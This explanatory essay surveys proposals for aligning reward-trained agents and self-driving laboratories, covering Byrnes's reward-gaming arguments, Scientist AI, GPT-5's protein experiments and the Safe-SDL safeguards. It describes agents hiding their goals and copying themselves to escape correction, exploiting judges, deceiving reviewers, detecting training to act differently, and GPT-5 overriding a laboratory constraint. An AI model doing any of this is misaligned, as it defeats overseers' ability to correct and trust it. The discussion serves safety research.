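Users' satisfaction is a signal that an agent could raise by pressuring or deceiving them. Byrnes says he may have misread the scheme, which the essay describes only briefly, but he doesn't think a cleverer way of learning the reward would change this.

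One natural fix is to train a judge on human examples of good and bad behaviour and use its verdicts as the reward. Chatbot developers already do something similar, but they optimise lightly, often with a penalty for drifting far from what the model learned in pretraining. If they optimise too hard, the model produces nonsense that the judge scores highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. Byrnes argues that an agent that learns all its skills from reward needs hard optimisation to become competent at all, and that it would find competent ways to exploit the judge rather than nonsense. The judge also can't penalise harm it doesn't detect, so an agent can score as well by hiding harm as by avoiding it.

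Byrnes still thinks a good reward function probably exists, because human brains seem to contain one. He guesses that the genome builds in compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out what that code is. So he allows that human values could have a source other than human text, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to write one down. The human example may not transfer to AI, since growing up nice might also require a human body and community.

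### Why "train, look, fix" would stop working

Engineers' standard way of dealing with a bad reward is to train the agent, look at what it does, and, if they don't like the result, turn it off and change something. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent circled to collect points instead of finishing the course. Its designers could add waypoints to the reward and try again.

Byrnes expects correction by programmers to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. It fails once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Just as someone who suspects the cafeteria will be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects its programmers to change its goals can prepare by hiding those goals and copying itself somewhere the programmers can't reach. Warning signs might appear before then, but Byrnes fears that developers would train away the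 visible ones and conclude they had solved the problem.

Timing is also a problem. The agents he has in mind choose between plans using a learned estimate of how good each would be, and the actual reward corrects that estimate only after they act. If an agent has already rewritten its reward or copied itself, the correction comes too late. The estimate and the reward can differ widely, as they do in people. Many people avoid an addictive drug that they know would feel good, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant and so in effect edits their own reward. That is sensible for the person, but a programmer would be alarmed to see an agent do it.

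Shorter-term goals would reduce the danger. An agent rewarded for the next hour's results has little reason to spend months accumulating power. Byrnes points out that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, who were studying a technique called MONA, treated long-term strategies that people can't understand as a hazard. Silver and Sutton present such strategies as an advantage. Byrnes reluctantly sides with Silver and Sutton on this, because he thinks MONA is too limiting and that truly general AI will probably need long-term goals.

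### What Silver and Sutton say to such worries

Silver addressed the problem on a DeepMind podcast in April 2025, in remarks Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would respond to people's distress, as in the essay's paperclip example. But he said he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes replies that an agent can also reduce signs of distress by suppressing them. He asks Silver to write code for a reward that means "support human well-being", and offers to show how an agent would game it. His request is partly fair, because a proposal this brief can't be tested. But a loophole in the formula would mean that an agent could gain by cheating. It wouldn't by itself mean that a particular agent would find the loophole and be able to use it.

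Sutton's public answers mostly concern attitudes to AI. In a talk that Byrnes discusses, he asked whether the threat was a property of AIs, which "don't even exist yet", or something people were projecting onto strangers. In September 2025 he told a Shanghai conference that fear of AI was exaggerated and that some people who stoke it benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He has also questioned the aim of alignment itself. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he argued in 2023 that people may one day find it desirable, even necessary, to give advanced agents autonomy.

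Byrnes answers that people can reason about machines that don't exist yet, as Silver and Sutton do throughout their essay. He adds that cooperation can be profitable but less profitable than exploitation. Europeans could have gained by trading fairly with Native Americans, but they gained more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Sutton does not say in these remarks what the reward function should contain. If he is right that advanced agents should eventually have autonomy, what they want matters more, because people will have given up the power to overrule them.

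### Whether useful agents would need reliable rewards anyway

A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post objected on more technical grounds that agents that game their rewards are often useless. If AIs that do research learn to write papers that impress graders but don't hold up, their abilities will stop improving until someone finds a lasting fix, and that fix might help with safety too. The great successes of pure reinforcement learning came in games, where the program had no way to cheat. On this view, real-world agents can't repeat those successes until developers have solved much of the alignment problem.

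Byrnes's answer is to have a person reward the agent by pressing a button. For example, the person asks the agent to make a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, investigates how it got there, and only then presses the button. People can judge a result without knowing how to produce it, just as they can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The agent would have to learn from rare, delayed rewards, but Byrnes expects any truly general AI to manage that. The method would keep producing useful work until the agent could seize the button.

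The button resembles Silver and Sutton's example of a user who judges the cake after eating it. Byrnes accepts that such feedback can make an agent useful but denies that it makes the agent care about anyone. He compares using it to controlling a person by being their only supplier of an addictive drug.

The commenter doubted that people could grade work this way without losing most of the benefit of automation. He also argued that an agent able to earn a billion dollars without seizing the button would be a sign that much of the problem was already solved. Byrnes agreed that it would be good news if an agent could seize the button and chose not to, but he worried about an agent that hadn't seized it only because it couldn't yet.

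Byrnes's argument seems stronger for physical products. Buyers can test an alloy by breaking a sample, so its maker has to fix gaming that produces weak alloys, but can make money without fixing gaming that nobody notices. Safety research is harder to grade. Byrnes thinks the button would fail there because the agent would learn to produce convincing arguments, and experts' long disagreements about alignment show that wrong arguments can convince people. Another commenter concluded that the order of events matters most, because the dangerous case is AI that can automate AI research before it can automate safety research.

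### Which systems the argument covers

Byrnes is writing about agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward. Ineffable Intelligence's planned superlearner, which would use no pretraining or human data, is a clear example. Sutton's Oak Lab also intends its agents to learn from their own experience instead of from people, and Sequoia Capital reports that Sutton considers even synthetic data "a big mistake".

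A language model that runs laboratory equipment is a different case, because it takes in readings without losing what it learned from text. Byrnes says that today's language models are not the threat he works on. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the podcast host Liron said he had become slightly less pessimistic because coding agents had grown far more capable while staying friendly and obedient. Byrnes, who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 90%, replied that he expects a different kind of AI with a different disposition. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also calls most current language models "pretty well aligned".

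Models that start with text and then train on results, like Periodic's Neon, fall in between. Byrnes distinguishes kindness that lasts from kindness that ends when betrayal becomes worthwhile. He argues that human raters can't tell the two apart, and that training that rewards success by any means favours the second. He offers this as a rough sketch, based partly on users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more.

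In the comments on Byrnes's 2026 post, one reader gave character training a better than even chance of keeping such models decent. Byrnes doubted that decency could survive open-ended learning, in which an AI keeps inventing new fields without human input. He had already asked a different commenter to imagine millions of language models doing this in a sealed box for thousands of years. Without some test for which ideas to keep, their errors would pile up. Byrnes thinks this test would become their real objective and gradually dilute whatever kindness they had learned from text.

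An automated laboratory could provide that kind of test. But an instrument reading can show that a theory is wrong without rewarding anyone for getting things done, and Byrnes moves rather quickly from the first role to the second. A reply in the same discussion argued that people become more effective by pursuing goals chosen in line with their values, and often notice when those goals and their values diverge. An AI might do the same, though nobody in the exchange explained how to ensure that it would.

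The argument applies least to a forecasting model. A weather model trained only on readings has no human values, but it doesn't choose actions to get results, so it can't pursue a goal ruthlessly. Connecting it to an agent that uses its forecasts to plan creates a system that does choose actions. WindBorne already does this to steer balloons, which can only move up or down.

### Where models' preferences come from

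Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that language models absorb human values from text. He traces values in living things to the need to stay alive. For example, animals evolved to dislike bitter berries because such berries are often poisonous. Language models have no body to maintain, so in his view they have no drives of their own and take their goals from users.

Heylighen and Byrnes disagree about whether a powerful AI could work without human values. Heylighen argues that it couldn't, because a mind needs values to judge what is relevant, and without them it would face more possibilities than any computer could search. Byrnes would expect a simple reward to provide enough focus, as it did for DeepMind's self-taught Go program, which was rewarded only for winning. The world is far more complicated than Go, so that example doesn't settle the disagreement,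 and Heylighen himself treats the gaming of rewards as a real problem.

Language models are getting less of their later training directly from people. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them, and kept those that dealt seriously with values. Two of the researchers assessed each paper.

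Smart and colleagues found that 79% of the papers never defined or described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% named no particular group whose values the AI should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated the model's answers. They also describe a trend they call "alignment without humans", in which researchers replace human annotators with synthetic data, simulated people and language models acting as judges. The papers' reasons include the cost, slowness and unreliability of human raters.

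These figures come from a sample built from four starting papers, all about training on human feedback or preferences, so preferences were likely to be common in it. The two readers of each paper agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values, which is only modestly better than chance because one answer was much more common than the other. The researchers noticed the move to synthetic data and model judges as they read, but gave no percentage for it.

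A judge that learned from human writing passes on some of what that writing contains, so the trend, if it is real, doesn't turn language models into the agents Byrnes fears. But it leaves fewer people able to object when the judge is wrong. It also makes pretraining a larger part of the human contribution, and an agent trained only on measurements would have no pretraining on human writing.

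## The view that an AI that knows little about people is safer

An agent that never learned from human writing would lack human values, but it would also know very little about how to fool people. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that this ignorance could make an AI safer. They use "human model" to mean anything an AI learns about what people want, approve of or do. They accept that their arguments aren't decisive, but think researchers have put too little work into safe AI without such a model.

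### Looking good and being good

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from how people check whether they are getting it, such as by approving or rejecting a design. An AI that models people learns about the checks because it can observe them.

Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs a city's transport system. Engineers try it on made-up cities first, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting figures. If the AI knows only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it also knows what reviewers like, the design may look good only because of that knowledge. They compare this to an exam, where a high mark means less if the student has studied past papers instead of the subject.

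As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of every 100 designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. They approve 27 good designs and 7 bad ones, so 79% of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI learns enough about the reviewers to get 60% of its bad designs past them. They approve 27 good designs and 42 bad ones, so only 39% of the approved designs are good. The AI seems to the reviewers to have improved, because they now approve about twice as many of its designs.

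Ignorance of people reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If engineers keep rejecting designs and adjusting the AI, they may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when somebody rebuilds the system. Their argument also assumes that a person does the checking, but an agent whose reward comes from a strength gauge doesn't need to understand people to fool the gauge.

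People who hold this view also worry about mistakes in building the AI. If a programmer accidentally puts a minus sign in front of the goal, an AI meant to solve puzzles would avoid solving them and be useless, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them, which could be horrifying. Similarly, an AI that can predict its overseers' mistakes needs only a small change to exploit those mistakes and manipulate them. And if an AI cares about people's welfare, outsiders can threaten those people to control it.

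### What the ignorance costs

Kumar and Garrabrant give their own list of drawbacks, starting with limited usefulness. An AI without a human model might work out how to build materials atom by atom, but it couldn't help anyone decide what to build.

People also have to specify tasks completely for an AI that knows little about them, and written goals usually leave out something that matters. In the invented alloy laboratory, a penalty on beryllium did not stop the agent from choosing cadmium. Kumar and Garrabrant answer that people, or other systems that don't model people, would first turn each task into a precise technical problem. That is plausible for "find an alloy that breaks above 1,200 megapascals", but much less so for "find an alloy we'd be happy to sell".

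It is also hard to keep an AI ignorant of people. A transport system's specification reveals something about the people it is meant to move, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. Physical measurements may reveal things about people too. An AI that learns from human corrections also learns about the people correcting it, so developers who want to avoid that have to give up some oversight that might have made the AI safer.

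Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should model people very well or not at all, and decide early. They expect an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Ineffable Intelligence's planned superlearner fits that description fairly well. But Silver wants to watch how it treats other agents, and living among them could teach it some of the social skills Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep out.

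### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a training plan of this kind, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, to check that it never considers anything beyond those problems.

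Hubinger doesn't think the training goal itself is safe. He expects the model best at solving such problems would probably have goals that put it at odds with people, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control. He hopes real training would stop short of that, because a model that never considers the outside world can't make plans about it. But a model confined to its own problems could still build another model that isn't. Developers would therefore have to prevent the model from running any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or make sure every such search considers only the immediate answer.

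STEM AI could have large benefits, and Hubinger mentions curing major illnesses. But it couldn't help researchers align later systems, because that work requires thinking about people. It might produce technology that makes powerful AI easier to build without improving anyone's understanding of how to make it safe.

In 2020 it was unclear whether this kind of training could keep up with training on language. Even Periodic Labs' model for interpreting X-ray patterns started from a general language model, which is a small piece of evidence that this kind of training would struggle to keep up.

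### Two different kinds of safety

Knowing little about people and having no goals are separate properties, and an AI can have either one without the other.

| | Pursues goals | Pursues no goals |
|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot about people | A language model working as an agent | Scientist AI, if it works as planned |
| Knows little about people | An agent that learns only from alloy tests | The silver-film model |

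Knowing little about people makes the alloy agent worse at manipulating them, but gives it no reason to care what happens to them, which is Byrnes's objection to such agents. Its ignorance may also be temporary, because a capable agent has a reason to study people as soon as they affect its results. Having no goals protects people differently, because a system without goals may know exactly how to deceive someone and still have no reason to do it.

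### How Scientist AI would work

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is trying to build an AI that knows a lot but is not an agent, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three parts: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. They argue that a dangerous agent needs all three. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its actions would be limited to giving probabilities.

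One part of it, the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. It favours theories that are short and fit well:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to lower the weight of theories that contain a hidden agent with its own plans, because describing the plans takes extra bits.

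The other part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of (share of the total weight × probability under that theory)

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI whether heating a new powder will release toxic gas (the numbers are invented). Theory A is 20 bits long, and the existing data has a probability of 0.1 under it. Theory B is 22 bits long, so its starting weight is a quarter of A's, but the data has a probability of 0.4 under it. The two theories therefore end up with equal weight. If the chance of toxic gas is 1% under A and 41% under B, the weighted average is 21%. An AI that had settled on A because it was simpler would have estimated 1%.

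Real questions involve too many theories to add up, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum, partly from examples that the world model generates. The network keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a long-term plan to form.

Scientist AI could also choose experiments without being rewarded for their results. It would pick the experiment most likely to narrow down the theories, people would run or simulate it, and the result would become part of the data. This resembles the Chicago laboratory's rule of measuring where its model was most uncertain. In the powder example, heating the powder yields about 0.21 bits of information on average, and one bit would settle which theory is right. An experiment with the same predicted outcome under both theories would yield no information.

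But heating the powder also has a 21% chance of producing toxic gas, and the formula for information gain doesn't include that risk. Bengio and colleagues would therefore also use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the risk of each proposed experiment and blocks any above a set threshold.

### Learning about people without copying them

Scientist AI would learn from human writing, so it wouldn't be ignorant of people. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed way to stop it from picking up human goals. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would enter the training data as facts, and almost everything else would enter as a record that somebody said something. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website made a claim about gravity in 2025, and the system would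 separately estimate whether the claim was true. It could learn a great deal about flattery, threats and lies in this way.

This scheme would treat instrument data, such as the Chicago laboratory's reading of 0.044, as fact, and a newspaper article about the laboratory as a claim. But the reading is a fact only about what the detectors recorded, and the film's true reflectivity must be inferred from it. Bengio and colleagues allow for occasional bad observations and suggest quality checks. They describe what the sorting step must achieve but have no finished algorithm for it.

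They rely on a rule they call consequence invariance to keep the predictor from developing goals. The predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after people read its answers can affect that training run, so it gets no reward for a forecast that makes itself come true. New observations can only be added in a later run with a larger dataset.

This rules out the kind of laboratory Zhang, Yang and colleagues want to build, which updates its model after every experiment. A laboratory could comply by collecting results in batches and starting a new training run each time. Even then, the experiments one predictor chose would shape the next predictor's training data. The safety argument assumes that nobody has arranged the data to steer the outcome, which is harder to check when an earlier version of the system chose much of the data.

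Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, given certain conditions:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all the predictors that training could start from were sorted into groups with similar training scores, *R* would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

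Those numbers are invented, and the limit is useful only if the real ones are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together. They say this is unlikely to happen by accident and that nothing in training favours it. The argument is reasonable, but it may underestimate how easily errors fit together. A single false belief about a chemical could make hundreds of answers wrong in the same direction, without any plan.

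### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio's research is based at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from donors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) makes a formal safety argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In July 2026 LawZero announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's main components. In November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* described the system as still being built.

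Researchers at LawZero have also run experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence it was. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. A model might therefore be able to recognise when it is in training and behave differently, which would make safety tests less reliable.

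The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports two practical objections to Scientist AI. The first is that customers want agents. Bengio replies that he has extended the design and believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The second objection is that Scientist AI may arrive too late, because leading models are improving fast and are expensive to match. Catching up is even harder because the full version can't start from an existing language model. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues plan to adapt existing models as guardrails, which would offer weaker assurances.

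### Dangerous chemistry and biology

An AI can know nothing about psychology and still help someone design a weapon, because the person asking supplies the motive. STEM AI would be especially open to this kind of misuse because it would know only science. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI to design bioweapons. A user could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

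Their main technical reply is the guardrail, which the 2026 paper defines more precisely. It withholds an answer if

log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld ≥ *α*

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.70, so a guardrail with *α* set to 0.5 would block it. People have to decide what counts as harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question. But people can describe harm in ordinary language, and the system would consider several interpretations of their description. A model that had never learned about people couldn't do that. A guardrail doesn't help if someone removes it, however, and the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures and laws.

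Developers could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into language models that anyone can download and modify. But a filter can't stop a model from using dangerous information that later appears in its input, for example through a search tool.

Filtering out information about people would be much harder than filtering out a narrow technical subject. Text about biological threats is rare and uses recognisable words, whereas nearly everything people write reveals something about them. A filter that removed all of that would leave little besides equations, measurements and code. The weakness with new input also matters more for a laboratory agent, because it receives data all day and might learn about its operators from it.

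Unlike STEM AI, a filter for dangerous biology removes some science and leaves in knowledge of people. Developers could filter out both dangerous biology and knowledge of people, but the model would be useful for fewer things.

### Forecasts that change what people do

Even a predictor without goals affects the world once people read its answers. Suppose a town asks whether its petrol stations will run out this weekend. If the predictor forecasts a shortage, drivers rush to fill up and the stations run out, but if it forecasts no shortage, drivers stay at home and the stations have enough. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the predictor gives, but a hidden preference could.

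In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking a predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. This stops the predictor from steering events through its answer, but the answer may become wrong once people read it. For instance, drivers who hear that a road will be jammed may take another one.

The 2026 paper treats publishing a forecast as an action whose effects the predictor can estimate. Separate code, which people can inspect, then uses criteria such as safety to choose among the forecasts that would come true once published. If none would, the code picks the one that comes closest.

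Much of physical science avoids this problem, because predicting an alloy's strength doesn't change the alloy. But predictions do affect which alloys a laboratory makes. If the model wrongly predicts that an alloy will perform poorly, the laboratory may never test it, and the mistake can stay in the model indefinitely. Choosing experiments where the model is uncertain helps only if it is uncertain about that alloy, so people may need to set aside some experiments for options the model has confidently ruled out.

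## The view that people can keep their values in the goals, limits and reviews

Many people who build self-driving laboratories don't expect the data to carry human values. They don't think it needs to, because people decide what the laboratory is for, which experiments it may run and whether to accept its findings.

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded LabOS, told the trade magazine GEN that scientists should set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks, interpret the results, and let AI run the experiments. He compared this to a driverless car whose passenger picks the destination. He also recommended adding a sentence to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

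Scientists from US national laboratories and universities took a similar position at a workshop in Denver in November 2024. They wanted people to oversee critical safety decisions even in laboratories that otherwise run themselves, according to *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024). They were still working out which decisions machines could safely make.

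An instruction like Cong's helps only if the AI follows it, and Cong accepts that AIs sometimes exceed their limits. So builders also use software that rejects forbidden experiments regardless of the AI's intent.

### GPT-5's protein recipes

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells, in a mixture of DNA, salts, fuel and lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria). The ingredients interact, so finding a cheap recipe takes many trials. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 search for such a recipe in Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. People set the goal of making a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

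GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 recipes, plus controls and samples of known concentration. Before the robots mixed anything, a program checked each design against rules that Ginkgo's staff had written about plate layout, controls, permitted volumes and ingredient stock. Some designs failed, so the team generated twice as many as it needed. Ginkgo's staff had already written the robots' instructions, so GPT-5 never had to. After each round, GPT-5 received the measured yields and designed the next one.

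Six rounds over six months covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. The whole project covered more than 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The cheapest recipe made protein for $422 a gram. The best published recipe cost $698 a gram and produced less protein per litre.

Smith and colleagues describe people doing more than the preparing, loading and unloading of materials that they say made up most of the human work. When GPT-5 criticised the variation between copies of the same recipe in its early notes, staff changed several stock solutions to make the dispensing more accurate. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the lysate, and gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. Performance jumped in that round, but the experiment can't show how much of the jump came from GPT-5.

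The cost figures raise a similar question:

cost per gram = cost per litre ÷ grams per litre

The earlier recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams of protein. The new one yields 3.04 grams, so at $422 a gram it must cost about $1,280 a litre. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both in every well. Much of the saving per litre therefore probably came from amounts the procedure fixed in advance. The $422 result also comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes, because the reactions yield more protein there than in the robots' plates.

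### What people checked

The program that screened GPT-5's designs tested whether the laboratory could carry them out. OpenAI says in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that this kept out experiments that look plausible in text but that robots can't perform. Two flawed plates got through, and staff discovered the flaws only after the robots had run the plates. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the total volume exceeded the limit. In the other, a unit-conversion error left every well with only two sugars and none of the other ingredients GPT-5 was meant to choose.

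Two bad plates in 480 is a low rate, and neither did any harm. But staff wrote the rule against overriding the buffer after GPT-5 had done it. A checklist catches only the mistakes its writers thought of, and in a laboratory that handles explosives or viruses, the first mistake they missed could be serious.

The team also needed a way to choose among designs that had passed the check. In the first three rounds, another language model critiqued and scored them in the role of a senior scientist. The team used no scoring in the next two rounds, and in the last round it graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts. Some of the best recipes came from designs the model critic had scored high and others from designs it had scored low, so its scores weren't shown to be of much use.

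People could follow GPT-5's thinking through its laboratory notebook, where it recorded how it had analysed the data, which results were confusing and what it proposed to test. Reshma Shetty, one of Ginkgo's founders, told NPR in June 2026 that seeing the first entry was a "really, really wild moment" (*Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots*). Soon there were so many entries and suggested ingredients that the team asked GPT-5 to rank its own suggestions. This was a sensible way to save time, but it meant that GPT-5 was reviewing part of its own work.

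GPT-5's conclusions needed checking too. In the last round, recipes with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 for those without. But GPT-5 had chosen which recipes got spermidine, so those recipes may also have been better in other ways. Smith and colleagues confirmed the medians but said GPT-5's explanations, while plausible, needed further experiments.

The project is a fair demonstration of the builders' view for a text-trained model doing low-risk work. GPT-5's parameters stayed the same throughout, and the most harm the model could easily have done was to waste a plate. Smith and colleagues note that a laboratory like this produces enough data for reinforcement learning. A model trained on that data would be a harder test of the view.

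Shetty and her co-founder Jason Kelly say people must still supply the right questions and constraints. If a laboratory's values come from its goals, it matters who sets them, because a malicious customer can supply bad goals. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told NPR he worries that AI will let people with little scientific training run experiments with questionable goals.

### Limits on physical danger

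A laboratory may be able to carry out an experiment that it shouldn't. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) called for safeguards against accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. *Safe-SDL* (2026), by researchers at several Chinese universities and institutes, proposes a set of safeguards and uses the term "Syntax-to-Safety Gap" for the difference between a well-formed command and a safe one. For example, "Add all the catalyst now" is well-formed, but the reaction may then release heat faster than the reactor can remove it.

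The first layer of protection is a list of permitted conditions, written as inequalities. If a reactor must not exceed 150 °C, the rule is *T* − 150 ≤ 0, where *T* is its temperature in °C. Other rules cover pressure, chemicals that mustn't mix and places a robot arm mustn't go.

A second layer checks each operation before it starts. The AI submits a request, and software reserves the equipment and records its current state. The software then runs the whole operation in a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory, and compares every stage with the rules. The hardware moves only if the simulated operation passes. Sensors then confirm the result, and the system keeps a signed log for audits.

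The third layer, called a control barrier function, works while the equipment is running. Suppose the safety margin is *h* = 150 − *T*. The controller applies the rule

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γh*

which means the temperature can rise no faster than *γ* × (150 − *T*). With *γ* set to 0.1 per minute, the limit is 10 °C a minute at 50 °C, 1 °C a minute at 140 °C and zero at 150 °C. If the AI asks for 5 °C a minute at 140 °C, the controller allows 1 °C. It changes the command only as much as safety requires. (The numbers are invented.)

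This works only while the controller can still slow the heating. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, no command will keep the temperature down, so the simulation has to catch the problem earlier. In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, an AI planned to inject a catalyst all at once, and the simulation predicted a temperature spike to 300 °C. The software rejected the plan and suggested a slower addition. The AI then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

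The simulation has to model the chemistry correctly. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions about new reactions until someone has measured how they behave, which is inconvenient for laboratories whose purpose is often to try new reactions.

*Safe-SDL* supports its design with existing benchmarks and examples from other systems, but reports no new trial of the complete framework. In the benchmarks, language models often missed laboratory hazards. That is a good reason to put checks outside the model, but it doesn't show how many dangerous plans these particular checks would stop, or how many safe ones they would block.

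The framework deals with physical hazards, not an AI's aims. This is partly a strength, because a temperature limit works equally well against a mistake and a plan to cause an explosion. But the same limit would allow a reaction that makes a poison at a safe temperature, unless a separate check, such as a list of banned chemicals, stopped it. It also does nothing about an AI looking for ways around the rules.

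### Levels of laboratory autonomy

*Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy, much like those for driverless cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advises | Control everything |
| 1 | Assists | Approve each step |
| 2 | Runs experiments | Monitor continuously |
| 3 | Works alone within strict limits | Stand by |
| 4 | Works alone for long periods | Check in periodically |
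| 5 | Works with full independence | Nothing (a theoretical endpoint) |

GPT-5's protein work fits level 3 best. *Safe-SDL* recommends that a laboratory move from level 2 to level 3 only after completing enough operations without incident, typically hundreds. After a safety incident, it returns to a lower level until people have found and fixed the cause.

Requiring hundreds of operations without an incident is a fairly low standard. After 300 such operations, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a laboratory running 200 operations a day would have about two incidents a day. A good record is also weaker evidence of safety once the laboratory starts doing something new, and some laboratories can now learn new procedures on their own.

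### What people still do in newer laboratories

People wrote the robots' instructions at Ginkgo, but *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own. The system, developed mainly at the University of Toronto around GPT-6 Astra, starts with a scientific goal, photographs of the room and details of the equipment. It builds a digital twin, works out which skills the robots lack, and develops them in simulation and then on the real machines. When a stirring device needed a holder for its vials, the system designed one, printed it and had a robot arm press it into place.

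In its main test, the system made quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow, in a plate with 96 wells. This took 236 liquid-handling commands and 19 robotic handling stages. People supplied the starting information, prepared the chemical solutions and approved the plan. The system needs a user's approval before it learns by trial and error on real equipment, and an operator can stop everything at any time. After the instruction file passed its checks, the system recorded a digital fingerprint of it, and the controller would have rejected an altered version.

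Bai and colleagues also use AI to help set the limits. One agent searches the simulation for hazards and generates guardrails that every physical command must pass through. An agent may well find dangers that people would miss. But the builders' view relies on limits to express what people will accept, and limits do this less well when an AI drafts them as well as the plan. People would need to review the guardrails at least as carefully as the experiments.

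Eve, a robot scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and revises its ideas. Its predecessor, Adam, studied yeast genes, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments. Eve began in drug discovery. It now studies brewer's yeast, and its makers have added language models and automated reasoning, according to Wik (2026) in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*.

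Researchers gave the system information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. Ross King, who leads the work, says people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight. Wik mentions no one approving individual experiments. On King's account, people approve a line of research more than any particular test. That seems reasonable for yeast but less so for a pathogen, because one experiment in an acceptable programme could be far more dangerous than the rest.

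### When instruments are faster than reviewers

The main objection to the builders' view is that people can't review results as fast as machines produce them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues give the example of LCLS-II, an X-ray laser in California that can collect in 30 seconds the data that used to take an hour. Its operators need minutes to adjust an experiment, and in five minutes it can collect what once took ten hours.

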